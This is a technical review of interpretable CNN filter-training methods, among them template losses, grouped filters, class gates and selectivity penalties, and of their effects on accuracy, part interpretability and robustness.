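The method assumes one object per image because a positive template has only one peak. Suppose a photograph shows two cats, with their heads eight columns apart on a 14 × 14 map. The template centred on the stronger response has the value τ there and −τ at the other head. Training therefore pushes the filter's response up at one head and down at the other. The same weights produce both responses, so if the heads look alike, the two adjustments cancel and the filter learns nothing from the picture. The mask then removes the weaker response, so the later layers can't distinguish two cats from one. This matters little for naming the animal, but it would rule out counting animals or finding each one in a crowded scene.

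If a picture contains both a cat and a dog but is labeled only "dog", the cat filters get the negative template, and training weakens their correct response to the cat.

The restriction to high layers also comes from the templates. With β = 4, the positive area covers about an eighth of the map, whatever the map's size. A filter in a low layer might detect vertical edges, which occur all over an animal's outline. The loss would penalize nearly all of these detections, and the mask would delete every edge outside one small diamond, leaving the layers above with fragments of the outline. An edge filter also has no sensible target category, because edges occur in every category.

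The method fails on textures for the same reason it fails on edges. Zhang and colleagues drew heatmaps of where the filters respond, and describe them as picking out distinct parts of an animal and ignoring the rest. That makes the heatmaps easy to read, but a classifier that ignores the rest of the animal loses any evidence there.

Categories can't share a part filter because the simplified gradient gives each filter only one target category. This is tolerable for six quite different animals, but not for closely related classes. The 200 bird species in CUB200 all have beaks. If a network had to tell the species apart, a beak filter would be assigned to one species, and training would suppress it on the other 199. Many species also differ mainly in plumage, which is closer to a texture than a part. Zhang and colleagues used CUB200 only to separate birds from other images, so their accuracy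 of 96.51% doesn't show how well the method would distinguish species.

The conference version of the paper describes new filters for textures as future work. Other researchers have since relaxed some of the method's assumptions. For example, *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020) describes a setting in which all classes share a few of the filters.

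### How many filters each class gets

If every filter belongs to one class, the classes have to divide the layer between them. The average shares are:

| Classes | Layer of 512 filters (VGG) | Layer of 256 filters (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85 | 43 |
| 30 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Eighty-five filters are plenty for the parts of a cat, and 17 still allow several for the head and a few for the legs and torso. The standard ImageNet task has 1,000 classes, so in a layer of 512 filters, at least 488 classes would have no filter of their own. The network would have to recognise those classes from weak responses in other classes' filters, but training is meant to suppress those responses.

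An ordinary network avoids this problem by reusing filters. A filter that responds to fur can help identify a hundred kinds of mammal, and the network can recognise a class from a combination of filters even if none of them is specific to that class.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that with many classes, each would have few filters unless the layer were made much larger, and they expect this shortage to lower accuracy "a bit". Keeping 17 filters per class for 1,000 classes would require 17,000 filters. If the layer received 512 maps from the layer below, its 3 × 3 filters would contain 9 × 512 × 17,000 ≈ 78 million weights, compared with 2.4 million for the layer added to VGG-16. If both interpretable layers had 17,000 filters, the upper one alone would need 2.6 billion weights.

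The published experiments used at most thirty classes, and at thirty the method still improved accuracy. Shen and colleagues, whose later loss also divides filters among categories, had the same concern and used only the six VOC animals for their multi-category networks. It is therefore unknown how quickly accuracy falls beyond thirty classes.

### Residual networks

Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks (ResNets), one of the most widely used families of image classifiers. A ResNet consists of blocks, and each block adds its output to its own input. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) writes this as

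y = x + F(x)

where x is the set of maps that enters the block, F(x) is what the block's filters compute from it, and y is the set that leaves. The skip connection is the path that carries x past the filters unchanged.

Suppose the seventh filter in a block's last layer responds only to heads and gives 10 at a cat's head. If the seventh incoming map already has a 6 at the leg, the block adds the two, and the seventh outgoing map has peaks at both the head and the leg even though the filter responds only to heads. The next block adds the output of its own seventh filter, so after several blocks the map combines the outputs of filters that may be unrelated.

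The filter loss has no obvious place in a network with skip connections. Applied to y, it would train the sum of several filters to have one peak, so any part name would describe the sum rather than a single filter. Applied to F(x), it could train the block's own filter, but the skip connection would still carry the response to the leg around the mask to later layers. Zhang and colleagues say they left these networks out for simplicity, and the only reason they give is the mixing of filters.

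Shen and colleagues later trained interpretable versions of two networks with such shortcuts, as baselines for their own method. DenseNet-121, the second of these, passes earlier maps forward too, but keeps them as separate maps instead of adding them. The accuracies for recognising one kind of animal are:

| Network | VOC, ordinary | VOC, interpretable | Birds, ordinary | Birds, interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
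| ResNet-18 | 97.77 | 93.30 | 99.81 | 97.12 |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29 | 96.55 | 99.92 | 99.22 |

ResNet-18 loses 4.5 points on VOC, more than any of the four original networks, and its error rate triples. DenseNet-121 loses 1.7 points. ResNet may lose more because it adds feature maps together, while DenseNet keeps them separate, but the two networks differ in many other ways, so these results can't establish the cause.

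The method can run on a ResNet, but the drawbacks are greater. It is less clear whether the filters follow parts as well as they do in a VGG network, because Shen and colleagues used their own measures of consistency instead of part interpretability and location instability. The missing comparison matters because ResNets also have polysemantic filters, such as the one that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers.

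### A filter with a name is not yet an explanation

According to Zhang and colleagues, an interpretable layer lets people identify "which object parts are memorized and used by the CNN for classification". Comparing a filter's activation with the picture is enough to show that the filter represents the head, for example, but not that the network uses the head to classify. Showing that requires following the activation through the remaining layers to the answer.

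The filter with the strongest activation may not contribute most to the network's decision. Suppose the later layers compute the score for "cat" by multiplying the head filter's activation by 0.1 and the torso filter's by 3, then adding the results. If a photograph produces activations of 20 and 4, the head contributes 2 points and the torso 12. Someone who looked only at the activations would wrongly conclude that the network recognised the cat by its head.

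The difference matters because a network can base its decision on an unexpected part of the image. In an earlier study cited in the paper, a network judged whether a person was wearing lipstick partly by looking at the eyes. Its answers could be accurate because lipstick and eye make-up often go together, but it would fail on anyone who wore only one of them. Finding a filter for lips in such a network would be falsely reassuring if the decision depended on the eyes.

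Part interpretability, location instability and semantic purity all concern what activates a filter. Even the test of detecting birds with single filters shows only that a filter carries useful information, which the network may not use.

Two analyses in the journal version address the decision. One uses a method from the same group to chart how the score for an image divides among the animal's parts. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2019) similarly aims to report how much each filter contributes to each prediction. These contributions are more informative than a list of active filters, because a filter with a high activation can still contribute little.

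Dividing a network's score into shares for each object part can hide how the parts work together. Suppose a network gives 10 points when it detects both a head and legs, and nothing when either is missing. A chart might credit each part with 5 points. A reader would then expect the score to fall to 5 without the legs, but it would fall to 0.

The other analysis covers false positives, images without the animal that the network classified as containing it. Zhang and colleagues named the top-layer filters of the VGG-16 networks for the VOC animals by hand, then marked the regions of each misclassified image that these filters had mistaken for parts. If the "head" filter of a cat network fires on a cushion, the network seems to have mistaken the cushion for a head.

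That is a reasonable hypothesis about the error, but the pictures don't test it. The filters also respond to other categories when the network gets the answer right, so the same filter might respond to cushions in many images that the network correctly rejects. Comparing those images with the errors would show whether the response is unusual. The analysis also leaves out the opposite error, where the network misses an animal.

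The papers report no experiment that changed a filter's activation and tested the effect on the answer. The simplest would set the filter's map to zero, rerun the remaining layers, and measure how far the score falls. If the network still classified the cushion as a cat with the "head" filters switched off, the cushion's resemblance to a head wasn't necessary for the mistake. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen filters would show whether the "head" filters matter more than others.

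In such an experiment, researchers would have to switch off all the filters for a part together. About 90% of the labelled filters in the cat network respond to the head or part of it, so if only one were switched off, the others might make up for it. Setting a map to zero can also give the later layers an input unlike any in training, which can lower the score for reasons unrelated to the part. That risk should be smaller here than in an ordinary network if training has made blank maps common, as the loss is designed to do.

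Covering the cat's head in the photograph would test whether the network uses the head, and whether it does so through the "head" filters. If those filters stop responding and the score falls, and restoring their original activations brings the score back, then the network was using the head through those filters.

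## Which later losses also shape filters, and do they work?

The filter loss of Zhang and colleagues scores each filter separately, rewarding a single compact peak. Later researchers have trained filters in groups, tied them to classes, or changed the training in ways that need no labels for the filters. Most of these methods produce the property they directly train for. It is less clear whether a single filter then represents a single part, because only one of the methods aims at parts, and its designers also designed its tests.

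### One concept, several filters

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) give the main reason to look beyond single filters. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and 682 concepts that people had outlined in photographs, from the same collection as Network Dissection. They compared two ways of marking each concept in a picture. One uses the single filter that best matches the concept. The other gives every filter in the layer a learned weight and marks each position where the weights of the active filters add up to more than zero. A filter counts as active at a position if its activation there is in its top 0.5%.

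Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a fur filter, 1 for a snout filter and −3 for a cat's-ear filter. A position where the fur and snout filters fire scores 3 and counts as dog. A position where the fur and cat's-ear filters fire scores −1 and doesn't count. The fur filter alone would have marked both positions as dog.

In the top convolutional layer, the combination of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 76% of the concepts, and for 88% when the task was only to decide whether a picture contained the concept. A combination can copy the best filter by giving the others a weight of zero, so the exceptions must come from poorly learned weights. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of these exceptions were concepts with few training images or very small objects.

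The number of filters needed was fairly small. Performance peaked at about 8 filters for parts and 16 for objects, out of 256 in the layer. (*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, from 2023, still uses a 16-filter version as one of its baselines.)

Filters also responded to more than one concept. One filter in the top layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. A person could reasonably name it "torso of a farm animal", but under the filter loss it could respond to only one of the three species.

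These results come from ordinary networks, so they don't rule out training a network to concentrate a part in one filter. But the filter loss doesn't seem to have done so. In the cat network, about nine in ten of the filters named by hand responded to the head or something on it. Each filter may be easy to interpret, but the head is spread over many of them, and the loss doesn't push them to differ.

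### Training filters in groups

Shen and colleagues cite Net2Vec as their reason for building what they call a compositional CNN. They accept that several filters will represent the same part, and divide a layer's filters into K groups. Feature maps should be similar within a group and different between groups.

The similarity of filters i and j is

s_ij = ρ_ij + 1

where ρ_ij is the correlation between their feature maps across all positions and training images, after subtracting each filter's average map. It is 1 when the maps rise and fall together, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one always rises as the other falls. Adding 1 keeps the similarity from going below zero. The loss is

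Loss = −Σ_k [ Σ_{i,j in group k} s_ij / Σ_{i in group k, j in whole layer} s_ij ]

For each group, the numerator is the sum of the similarities between filters in the group, and the denominator is the sum of the similarities between those filters and every filter in the layer. The ratio is higher when a larger share of the group's total similarity is between its own filters.

Take four filters in two groups of two. Each filter has a similarity of 2 with itself, which counts towards both sums:

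| Correlation within each group | Correlation between groups | Ratio for each group | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6/10 = 0.60 | −1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 7.6/11.6 = 0.66 | −1.31 |
| 0.8 | −0.5 | 7.6/9.6 = 0.79 | −1.58 |

In this example, making the groups less alike lowers the loss more than making the filters within each group more alike. Filters for two parts of an animal can have a negative correlation, because the head filters are inactive where the torso filters fire.

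The method learns which filters belong together during training. Adding K to the loss turns it into a sum of external similarity divided by total similarity, with one term for each group. Spectral clustering, a standard method for cutting a network of linked points into clusters with weak links between them, minimises the same quantity. Shen and colleagues treat the filters as points and their similarities as links. They train the weights for one pass through the images with the grouping fixed, run the clustering to update the groups, and repeat.

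Networks that recognise one animal had five groups of filters. VGG-16 has 512 filters in its top layer, so an average group has about 100. The filters in a group are each meant to cover nearly the whole part, and the small differences between them are expected to record variations in the part's appearance. The layer therefore has far fewer distinct patterns than filters. Networks trained on faces had 16 groups, and the pictures suggest that 16 groups give finer patterns than 8.

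#### Regions without a fixed shape

The loss compares feature maps with each other instead of with templates, so a group of filters can cover a patch of sky, a wing or a long neck as long as their maps are correlated. It should also work when a picture contains two cats, because every head filter can fire on both heads without lowering the correlation. The diamond-shaped templates rule out both regions of these shapes and filters that fire on two heads.

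However, the filters in a group can agree with one another without responding to the same part in every image, even though Shen and colleagues argue that they verify one another and so keep their pattern stable. Suppose every filter in one group fires on the head in photographs taken from the front and on the tail in photographs taken from behind, while a second group does the reverse. The maps within each group would still agree perfectly, and the two groups would never overlap. The template loss doesn't rule out this kind of switching either.

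#### Several categories

When a network has to recognise several animals, a second loss makes each group of filters specialise. For each image p, let z_p be the list of each group's average activation. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their lists, which is large when the same groups are active in both. The loss has the same form as before, with images in place of filters and categories in place of groups. Two cat photographs should therefore activate the same groups, while a cat photograph and a dog photograph should activate different ones.

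Unlike the first loss, this one needs category labels. A group can still respond to more than one category, since nothing assigns it a single target. Shen and colleagues used 16 groups for six animals, which is fewer than three groups per animal on average.

#### Residual networks

Shen and colleagues applied the group loss to two VGG networks, two DenseNets and two ResNets. It acts on the top convolutional layer in the VGGs and DenseNets, and on a somewhat lower layer in the ResNets. Skip connections interfere less with the group loss than with the template loss, because the group loss allows a map to have two peaks if the rest of its group has the same two. Shen and colleagues don't specify whether the loss acts before or after a block adds its input to its output. If it acts after, the groups consist of sums of filters rather than single filters.

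#### Did the groups become more consistent?

Shen and colleagues measured how a filter's active area divides among labelled regions, such as the head, torso, legs and background. If P_j is the share that falls on region j, the filter's inconsistency is the entropy −Σ P_j log P_j. A filter with 90% of its area on the head and 10% on the background scores 0.47 bits, and one that alternates between head and torso scores 1 bit. Unlike semantic purity, this measure detects a filter that switches between parts.

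The researchers also measured diversity, the share of pixels covered by the active areas of at least 20% of the filters, and plotted inconsistency against it at different activation thresholds. At the same diversity, the compositional networks were more consistent than both ordinary networks and networks trained with the template loss. The ordinary filters scored close to feature maps randomly shuffled between images, which fits the location results for ordinary networks.

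Two evaluation choices favour the group loss. The first choice is to count a pixel as covered when 20% of the filters cover it. With five equal groups, a single group is enough. Filters trained with the template loss have small active areas by design, and some of those networks never reached the higher diversity values. The second choice is to treat the whole background as one region, so a filter that fired on grass in one picture and a fence in the next would get a perfect score.

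For networks that classify several animals, each category has only two regions, "animal" and "background". The test can therefore show that a filter responds to cats, but not which part of a cat it responds to.

The accuracies, in per cent, are easier to compare:

| Network and task | Ordinary | Template loss and mask | Group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, one VOC animal | 98.66 | 95.39 | 97.12 |
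| VGG-16, birds | 99.86 | 96.51 | 99.27 |
| ResNet-18, one VOC animal | 97.77 | 93.30 | 96.90 |
| DenseNet-121, birds | 99.92 | 99.22 | 98.83 |
| VGG-16, six VOC animals | 89.71 | 91.60 | 87.51 |

On single animals, the group loss usually costs about half as much accuracy as the template loss, or less. On six animals the order reverses. The template loss had improved VGG-16 by 1.9 points, while the group loss makes it 2.2 points worse. (On the same task, it raises DenseNet-121 slightly, from 91.28 to 91.75.)

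The VGG-16 comparison isn't quite fair. The figures for the template loss are identical to those in the paper by Zhang and colleagues, but Shen and colleagues gave their own VGGs batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and often helps accuracy. They also started from networks already trained on the task, not from a new layer with random weights.

### Tying a filter to a class with a gate

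*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, by Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, aims for filters that each matter for only one or a few classes, rather than filters that find parts. The method learns which classes each filter matters for.

The method adds a table of gates, each between 0 and 1, to the last convolutional layer, with a row for each class and a column for each filter. For an image of class y, the gated pass multiplies each filter's map by that filter's gate in row y. If a filter's gates are 1 for trucks, 0.6 for cars and 0 for cats, an activation of 10 stays 10 on a truck, but becomes 6 on a car and 0 on a cat.

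The training objective has three terms:

L = CE(ordinary) + λ₁ · CE(gated) + λ₂ · d(‖G‖₁, g)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, computed once without the gates and once with them. ‖G‖₁ is the sum of all the gates, and d penalises it only when it exceeds the limit g. After each update, the method rescales every filter's gates so that the largest is 1, which stops the penalty from closing a filter to every class.

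#### Why the passes alternate

Training jointly on both classification losses didn't work well. Most filters are shut off in the gated pass, so it produces a much weaker gradient than the ordinary pass, and the ordinary gradient dominates. Liang and colleagues therefore alternate between the two passes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one epoch in three uses the gates. On the six VOC animals, the first ten epochs are ordinary, and after that two in three use the gates. Accuracy swings at first, then settles slightly above what joint training reaches.

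The ordinary epochs also prevent a shortcut that the gated ones allow. In a gated pass, the open filters depend on the correct label, so the network could learn to predict "cat" whenever the cat filters are open, even if those filters respond equally to every image. In an ordinary pass every filter is open, so the network has to make its cat filters respond more to cats than to other animals.

The finished network runs without the gates because they need labels. The later layers can process ungated maps because they already received them during the ordinary epochs.

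#### What the gates changed

To measure how closely filters match classes, Liang and colleagues averaged each filter's map into one number per image and estimated the mutual information between that number and each class. They then took each filter's highest score across the classes and averaged these scores over all filters. On CIFAR-10, this average rose from 0.112 to 0.160. A perfect detector for one of the ten classes would score 0.325 in the units their software returns, so the average rose from about a third of the maximum to about half.

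Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 91.92% with gates and 91.69% without. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.76% to 67.84% with gates. The paper describes the accuracies as comparable, but a drop of almost two points matters on this task.

The ImageNet result is still encouraging because the layer had only 512 filters to divide among far more classes. Each filter's gates added up to about 1.6, so the layer had roughly 0.8 of a filter per class. The method kept most of the accuracy by letting classes share filters.

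Liang and colleagues also removed filters to test whether they were necessary, which the papers on the template loss did not do. When they deleted the filters with a gate above 0.5 for "plane", the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network still could after they deleted the 10% of its filters that planes activated most. They removed similar numbers of filters from the two networks but chose them by different rules, so the ordinary network might also have failed if they had removed the filters that contributed most to "plane".

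In another experiment, the researchers fixed the gates by hand in a layer of 64 filters. They used the division found across 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, where each class had ended up with about six filters of its own and all classes shared about four more. Filters that responded most to different classes then had weights about half as correlated as in an ordinary network, which suggests less duplication between classes.

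Mistakes also became easier to interpret. When the network misclassified an image, the active filters often belonged to a related class with shared filters, as with car and truck or ship and plane.

The template loss trains a filter to stay inactive on other classes and to produce a single peak on its own class. The gates train only for inactivity on other classes, so they don't require a filter to respond in one place. A gated cat filter could fire on the head, over the whole body, or on a sofa that appears behind many cats. Liang and colleagues found that single filters located most of the VOC animals better after training with gates. But they measured overlap with the whole animal, so a filter for just the ear does worse than one for the entire cat. Shen and colleagues similarly object that class-specific filters can't represent parts or regions.

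### Giving each class its own block

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, replace the learned gates with a fixed division. They split the features in a network's second-to-last layer into equal blocks, one for each class. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five, and the 12 left over should stay inactive on every image. The penalty for an image of class y is

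Penalty = (1/|O_y|) · Σ_{j in O_y} h_j²

where h_j is the value of feature j, and O_y contains the 507 features outside the block for class y. The penalty acts directly on unwanted activity, while a gate only blocks it during some of the training. It also allows no sharing, so a wheel feature can't belong to both cars and trucks.

In the ResNet-18 that Samanta and colleagues trained, each of these features is the average of a whole feature map, so the penalty does not depend on where in the picture a filter fired.

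The method does not constrain the features inside a block, and the paper states that they remain polysemantic. In its examples, however, the features respond to varied attributes of a single class. One feature may respond to the front view of an object and another to its side. Such features are closer to the "multifaceted" neurons of the Polytope Lens paper than to neurons that respond to unrelated objects.

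Penalising activity outside each class's block made the features sparser. On CIFAR-100, about 58% of them were inactive on an average image, compared with 11% after ordinary training. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the share rose from under 2% to 28%. If each class used only its own block, 99% would be inactive. The penalty squares the activations, which helps explain the gap because small values are pushed only weakly towards zero.

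Samanta and colleagues also report that the ten images that most strongly activate a feature belonged to the same class more often. But the paper defines this score in two ways. One counts how many of the ten images belong to the most common class among them, and the other counts how many belong to the class whose block contains the feature. An ordinary network would automatically score badly under the second definition, because its features aren't assigned to classes.

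The paper's main claim is that CCAR makes classifiers more robust. With 90% of the labels replaced at random, a CIFAR-100 classifier reached 74.2% accuracy with CCAR and 52.7% without it. It isn't clear whether the wrong labels were present while the network learned its filters, or only during the training of a new final layer on top. If they were present only for the final layer, the result shows that the classes were already easy to separate, not that the filters learned well from bad labels. CCAR also improved accuracy under random pixel noise and under attacks that change the image in a single step, but not under a stronger attack that refines the change over 20 steps.

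### Organising a layer without cleaning its units

A network might become easier to analyse even if its individual units stay mixed. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested this with a penalty borrowed from work on brain-like networks. "Monosemantic" is the opposite of polysemantic. The method lays out a layer's units on a grid and adds

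α · Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖²

to the loss, summed over neighbouring units i and j, where w_i is the list of weights of unit i. Neighbours should therefore end up with similar weights, and similar functions should gather in the same area. No labels enter the penalty.

The network was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and exchanges information between them instead of sliding filters over the image as a CNN does. The researchers trained it on 100 ImageNet classes, with three runs at each of three penalty strengths.

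One experiment used activation patching to test the effect of units as a set. The activations of the 16 units that a class activated most were recorded on an image of that class, then copied into the network while it processed an image of something else. Without the penalty, this changed the network's scores 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units did. At the highest penalty strength, the ratio was 2.79.

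Single units became no more selective. Their selectivity score went from 0.234 to 0.236, a change well within the variation between runs. The score is 1 for a unit active on only one class and 0 for a unit equally active on all classes.

So the units that respond to a class have more combined influence, though each is as mixed as before. The evidence that they form a cluster on the grid is weak. Ranka and colleagues chose the 16 units by activation, not by position, and they were only 6% closer together with the penalty than without it. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, overstates the evidence because it counts 20 classes in each of three runs as 60 separate results. With one result per run, p is 0.08, and three runs are too few for a firm conclusion.

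The penalty lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 59.6%. In a smaller transformer, trained only once at each penalty strength, the highest ratio was 1.42. The paper also acknowledges that measuring selectivity for whole classes might miss units that became purer detectors of a texture or a part. It leaves CNNs to future work, so the result is only weak evidence of how a convolutional filter would respond.

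### Dropout and sparsity

Some ordinary training choices affect how readable filters are, even without a loss designed to do so. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, measured readability by comparing the image patches that most activate each unit. They used CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and captions, to turn each patch into a list of numbers that is similar for patches with similar content.

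A unit's clarity is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of its patches. To compute polysemanticity, the method sorts the patches into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. Suppose two of a filter's four top patches show clocks and the other two show cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.9 between patches of the same kind and 0.3 between patches of different kinds. The filter's clarity is 0.5 and its polysemanticity is 0.68. If all four patches showed clocks, the scores would be 0.9 and 0.05. A third measure, redundancy, averages each unit's similarity to the unit most like it.

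People outside the project checked these measures, an advantage over those for the other losses. More than 200 paid participants judged sets of patches, and the computed scores correlated with their answers at 0.74 or higher.

Dreyer and colleagues first varied dropout, which sets a random fraction of activations to zero at each training step. In a VGG-13, dropout made units clearer but also more redundant. The redundancy makes sense because similar units can compensate when one is dropped. Dropout had little effect on two ResNets.

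They then added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations' absolute values and so pushes the network to keep units inactive. This improved all the measures, making units clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant.

The L1 penalty doesn't specify a part, class or location. If it alone can make filters noticeably clearer, some of the benefit of the more elaborate losses might come from making activations rarer. CCAR would be the first loss to test for this, because its penalty also lowers activations, though only those outside the correct block.

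The same measures give some support to the idea that having too few filters causes mixing. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, the narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic units, while the larger ResNet-101 had more redundant ones. These networks differ in depth as well as width, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Clarity depends entirely on a unit's strongest responses. Fong and Vedaldi had already warned that these can mislead. The best "dog" filter in their AlexNet had no activation above the threshold in many pictures of dogs, so its strongest images overstated how well it represented dogs. A filter could also look clear in its top 30 patches and still respond weakly to many other things.

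### The methods side by side

| Method | What it rewards in a filter | Labels used to shape filters | Tested on | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template loss | One compact peak on its own class, silence on others | Class labels | AlexNet, VGG, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 | Overlap with parts, steadiness of peaks, selectivity |
| Group loss of Shen and colleagues | Maps like those of its group and unlike the rest | None for one category, class labels for several | VGG, ResNet, DenseNet | Consistency of the region covered |
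| Gates of Liang and colleagues | Usefulness for one or a few classes | Class labels | AlexNet, ResNet | Match between filters and classes, location of whole objects |
| Class blocks of Samanta and colleagues | Silence outside a preassigned class | Class labels | ResNet-18 | Sparsity, resistance to some kinds of noise |
| Topographic penalty of Ranka and colleagues | Weights like those of its neighbours | None | Vision transformers | Influence of a class's top units as a set |
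| L1 penalty of Dreyer and colleagues | Low activation overall | None | ImageNet classifiers | Clarity, polysemanticity, redundancy |

Only Shen and colleagues compared their method with the template loss. The other rows can't be ranked against it because no two of them share a measure. A network with gates might have very selective filters but no part detectors. The clarity score would be the easiest common test, because it needs no part labels and works on any trained network. The comparison should also include a network trained with only an L1 penalty, to check whether templates, groups or gates add anything to sparsity alone.

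## Does a network work better when its filters answer to one class?

The inter-category half of the filter loss rewards a filter for responding to one class and staying inactive on all others. Such a filter is easier to name, but it may not help the network classify images. Researchers have tested this by training networks to be more or less class-selective than they would naturally become. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried, while decreasing it often did little harm.

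The interpretable networks of Zhang and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they have more selective filters and tell several animals apart more accurately. But the selectivity may not be the cause of the higher accuracy.

### The selectivity index

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, measured a filter's class selectivity as

SI = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

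A filter's response to an image is the mean of its map after the ReLU, and its class average is the mean response over the images of that class. The highest class average is μ_max, and the mean of the others is μ_−max. The index ranges from 0, when the filter responds equally to all classes, to 1, when it responds to only one.

Suppose a filter averages 9 on cats, 3 on dogs, 2 on sheep, and 0 on birds, cows and horses. The other five classes have a mean of 1, so the index is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. If the filter responded as strongly to dogs as to cats, the index would still be 0.61.

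With more classes, a second strong response lowers the index even less. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a filter that averages 10 on digital clocks, 10 on cauliflowers and 0 on everything else has an index of 0.998. So a high index doesn't rule out a polysemantic filter. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge the opposite problem, that a filter with a little information about many classes has a low index.

### Turning selectivity up and down

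The index changes smoothly with the network's weights, so it can go straight into the training loss:

Loss = cross-entropy − α · (mean selectivity)

A positive α rewards selective filters and a negative α penalises them. With α = −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the network's loss. The loss term averages selectivity within each layer first, then across layers, so that later layers don't dominate just because they usually have more filters. If a layer of 64 filters averages 0.2 and a layer of 512 averages 0.6, the result is 0.4, whereas a plain average over all the filters would be 0.56. The mean excludes the output layer, which has to be selective to predict a class.

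Earlier studies had mostly deleted single filters from trained networks, with conflicting results. Deleting a filter shows whether the trained network relies on it, but not whether the network needed to learn a selective filter.

Leavitt and Morcos trained a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. They also trained a ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG16 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They repeated each setting 20 times with different random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the main results:

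| Network | Selectivity without the extra term | When they lowered it | When they raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | Accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6% at 0.22, and was back to about 51.6% at 0.12 | Accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5 |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | No loss at about 0.09, and a loss of 2 points near zero | Accuracy fell by 5 points at α = 0.7 |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | A loss of 0.5 points at 0.07 and about 1 point at 0.03 | Accuracy already fell significantly at α = 0.1 |

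Only ResNet18 became more accurate when its filters were less selective. But removing most of the selectivity did little harm to accuracy in any of the three networks, while even a small increase in selectivity reduced it in all of them. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that ordinary training already produces about as much selectivity as a network can have without becoming less accurate.

### Could the network be hiding its selectivity?

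A network could lower the index without becoming less selective if it spread class information over several filters. Similarly, in the earlier example of two filters that respond to a mixture of head and leg, the next layer could still separate head from leg perfectly by combining the filters.

To check whether class selectivity had just shifted from single filters to combinations of filters, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation of its activations that gave the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as they penalised selectivity more strongly, so not all of the selectivity had shifted. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the networks may still have had class-selective directions there that no longer lined up with single filters.

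They also checked two other explanations for the harm from raising selectivity. The first was that a positive α left more of ResNet20's filters never firing. A modified ReLU that lets some negative activation through made these filters active again, but accuracy still fell sharply. The second was that a filter could get a high selectivity index by firing on only a handful of images. But at α = 0.7, most of ResNet20's filters still responded to over 80% of the images, and accuracy had already dropped by 5 points.

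### When only the last layers change

In these experiments, Leavitt and Morcos applied the extra term to every convolutional layer, while the filter loss applies only to the top two. Their closest test to the filter loss is a control in which they changed selectivity in only the last three layers.

Lowering class selectivity in the later layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, and only over a narrow range of settings. It made ResNet20 less accurate. Most of the benefit therefore came from the early layers, and the study gives little reason to make filters near the output less selective.

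Even in the last three layers, raising selectivity immediately lowered accuracy in both networks. The result surprised Leavitt and Morcos because those layers feed an output that has to be selective. It is the most direct evidence against the idea that the inter-category term should improve accuracy.

### Damaged photographs and deliberate attacks

A classifier may do well on clean test images but fail on blurred or noisy ones. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in a companion study, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), using the same loss. They distinguished natural corruptions, which degrade an image without reference to the network, from adversarial attacks, which are designed to mislead it.

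Less selective networks were more accurate on images with natural corruptions. On Tiny ImageNet images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, reducing ResNet18's selectivity (α = −2) raised its average accuracy from 13.5% to 17%. Accuracy improved on all 15 kinds, and a ResNet50 improved on 14 of them. Small increases in selectivity made no difference, and larger ones lowered accuracy.

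Part of this gain could come from better accuracy on clean images. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), an earlier workshop paper by the same authors, corrected for this by dividing accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. Lower selectivity still helped ResNet18 on 12 of the 15 kinds of corruption.

Leavitt and Morcos tested networks against single-step and multi-step adversarial attacks. Under both, accuracy held up better in more selective networks, at least once the attack was strong enough to outweigh the differences in clean accuracy.

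One proposed explanation is that a change to the image affects a less selective network's activations in more independent directions, and that its filters are more uniformly sensitive to the change. This may dilute random damage, but it also gives an attacker more directions to exploit. The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove that these properties cause the difference in robustness.

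Training for robustness also affects how selective filters are. Training on adversarial images made them more selective, while AugMix, a training method that improves robustness, made them less so. Neither type of robustness carried over to ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Performance there was similar at every level of selectivity.

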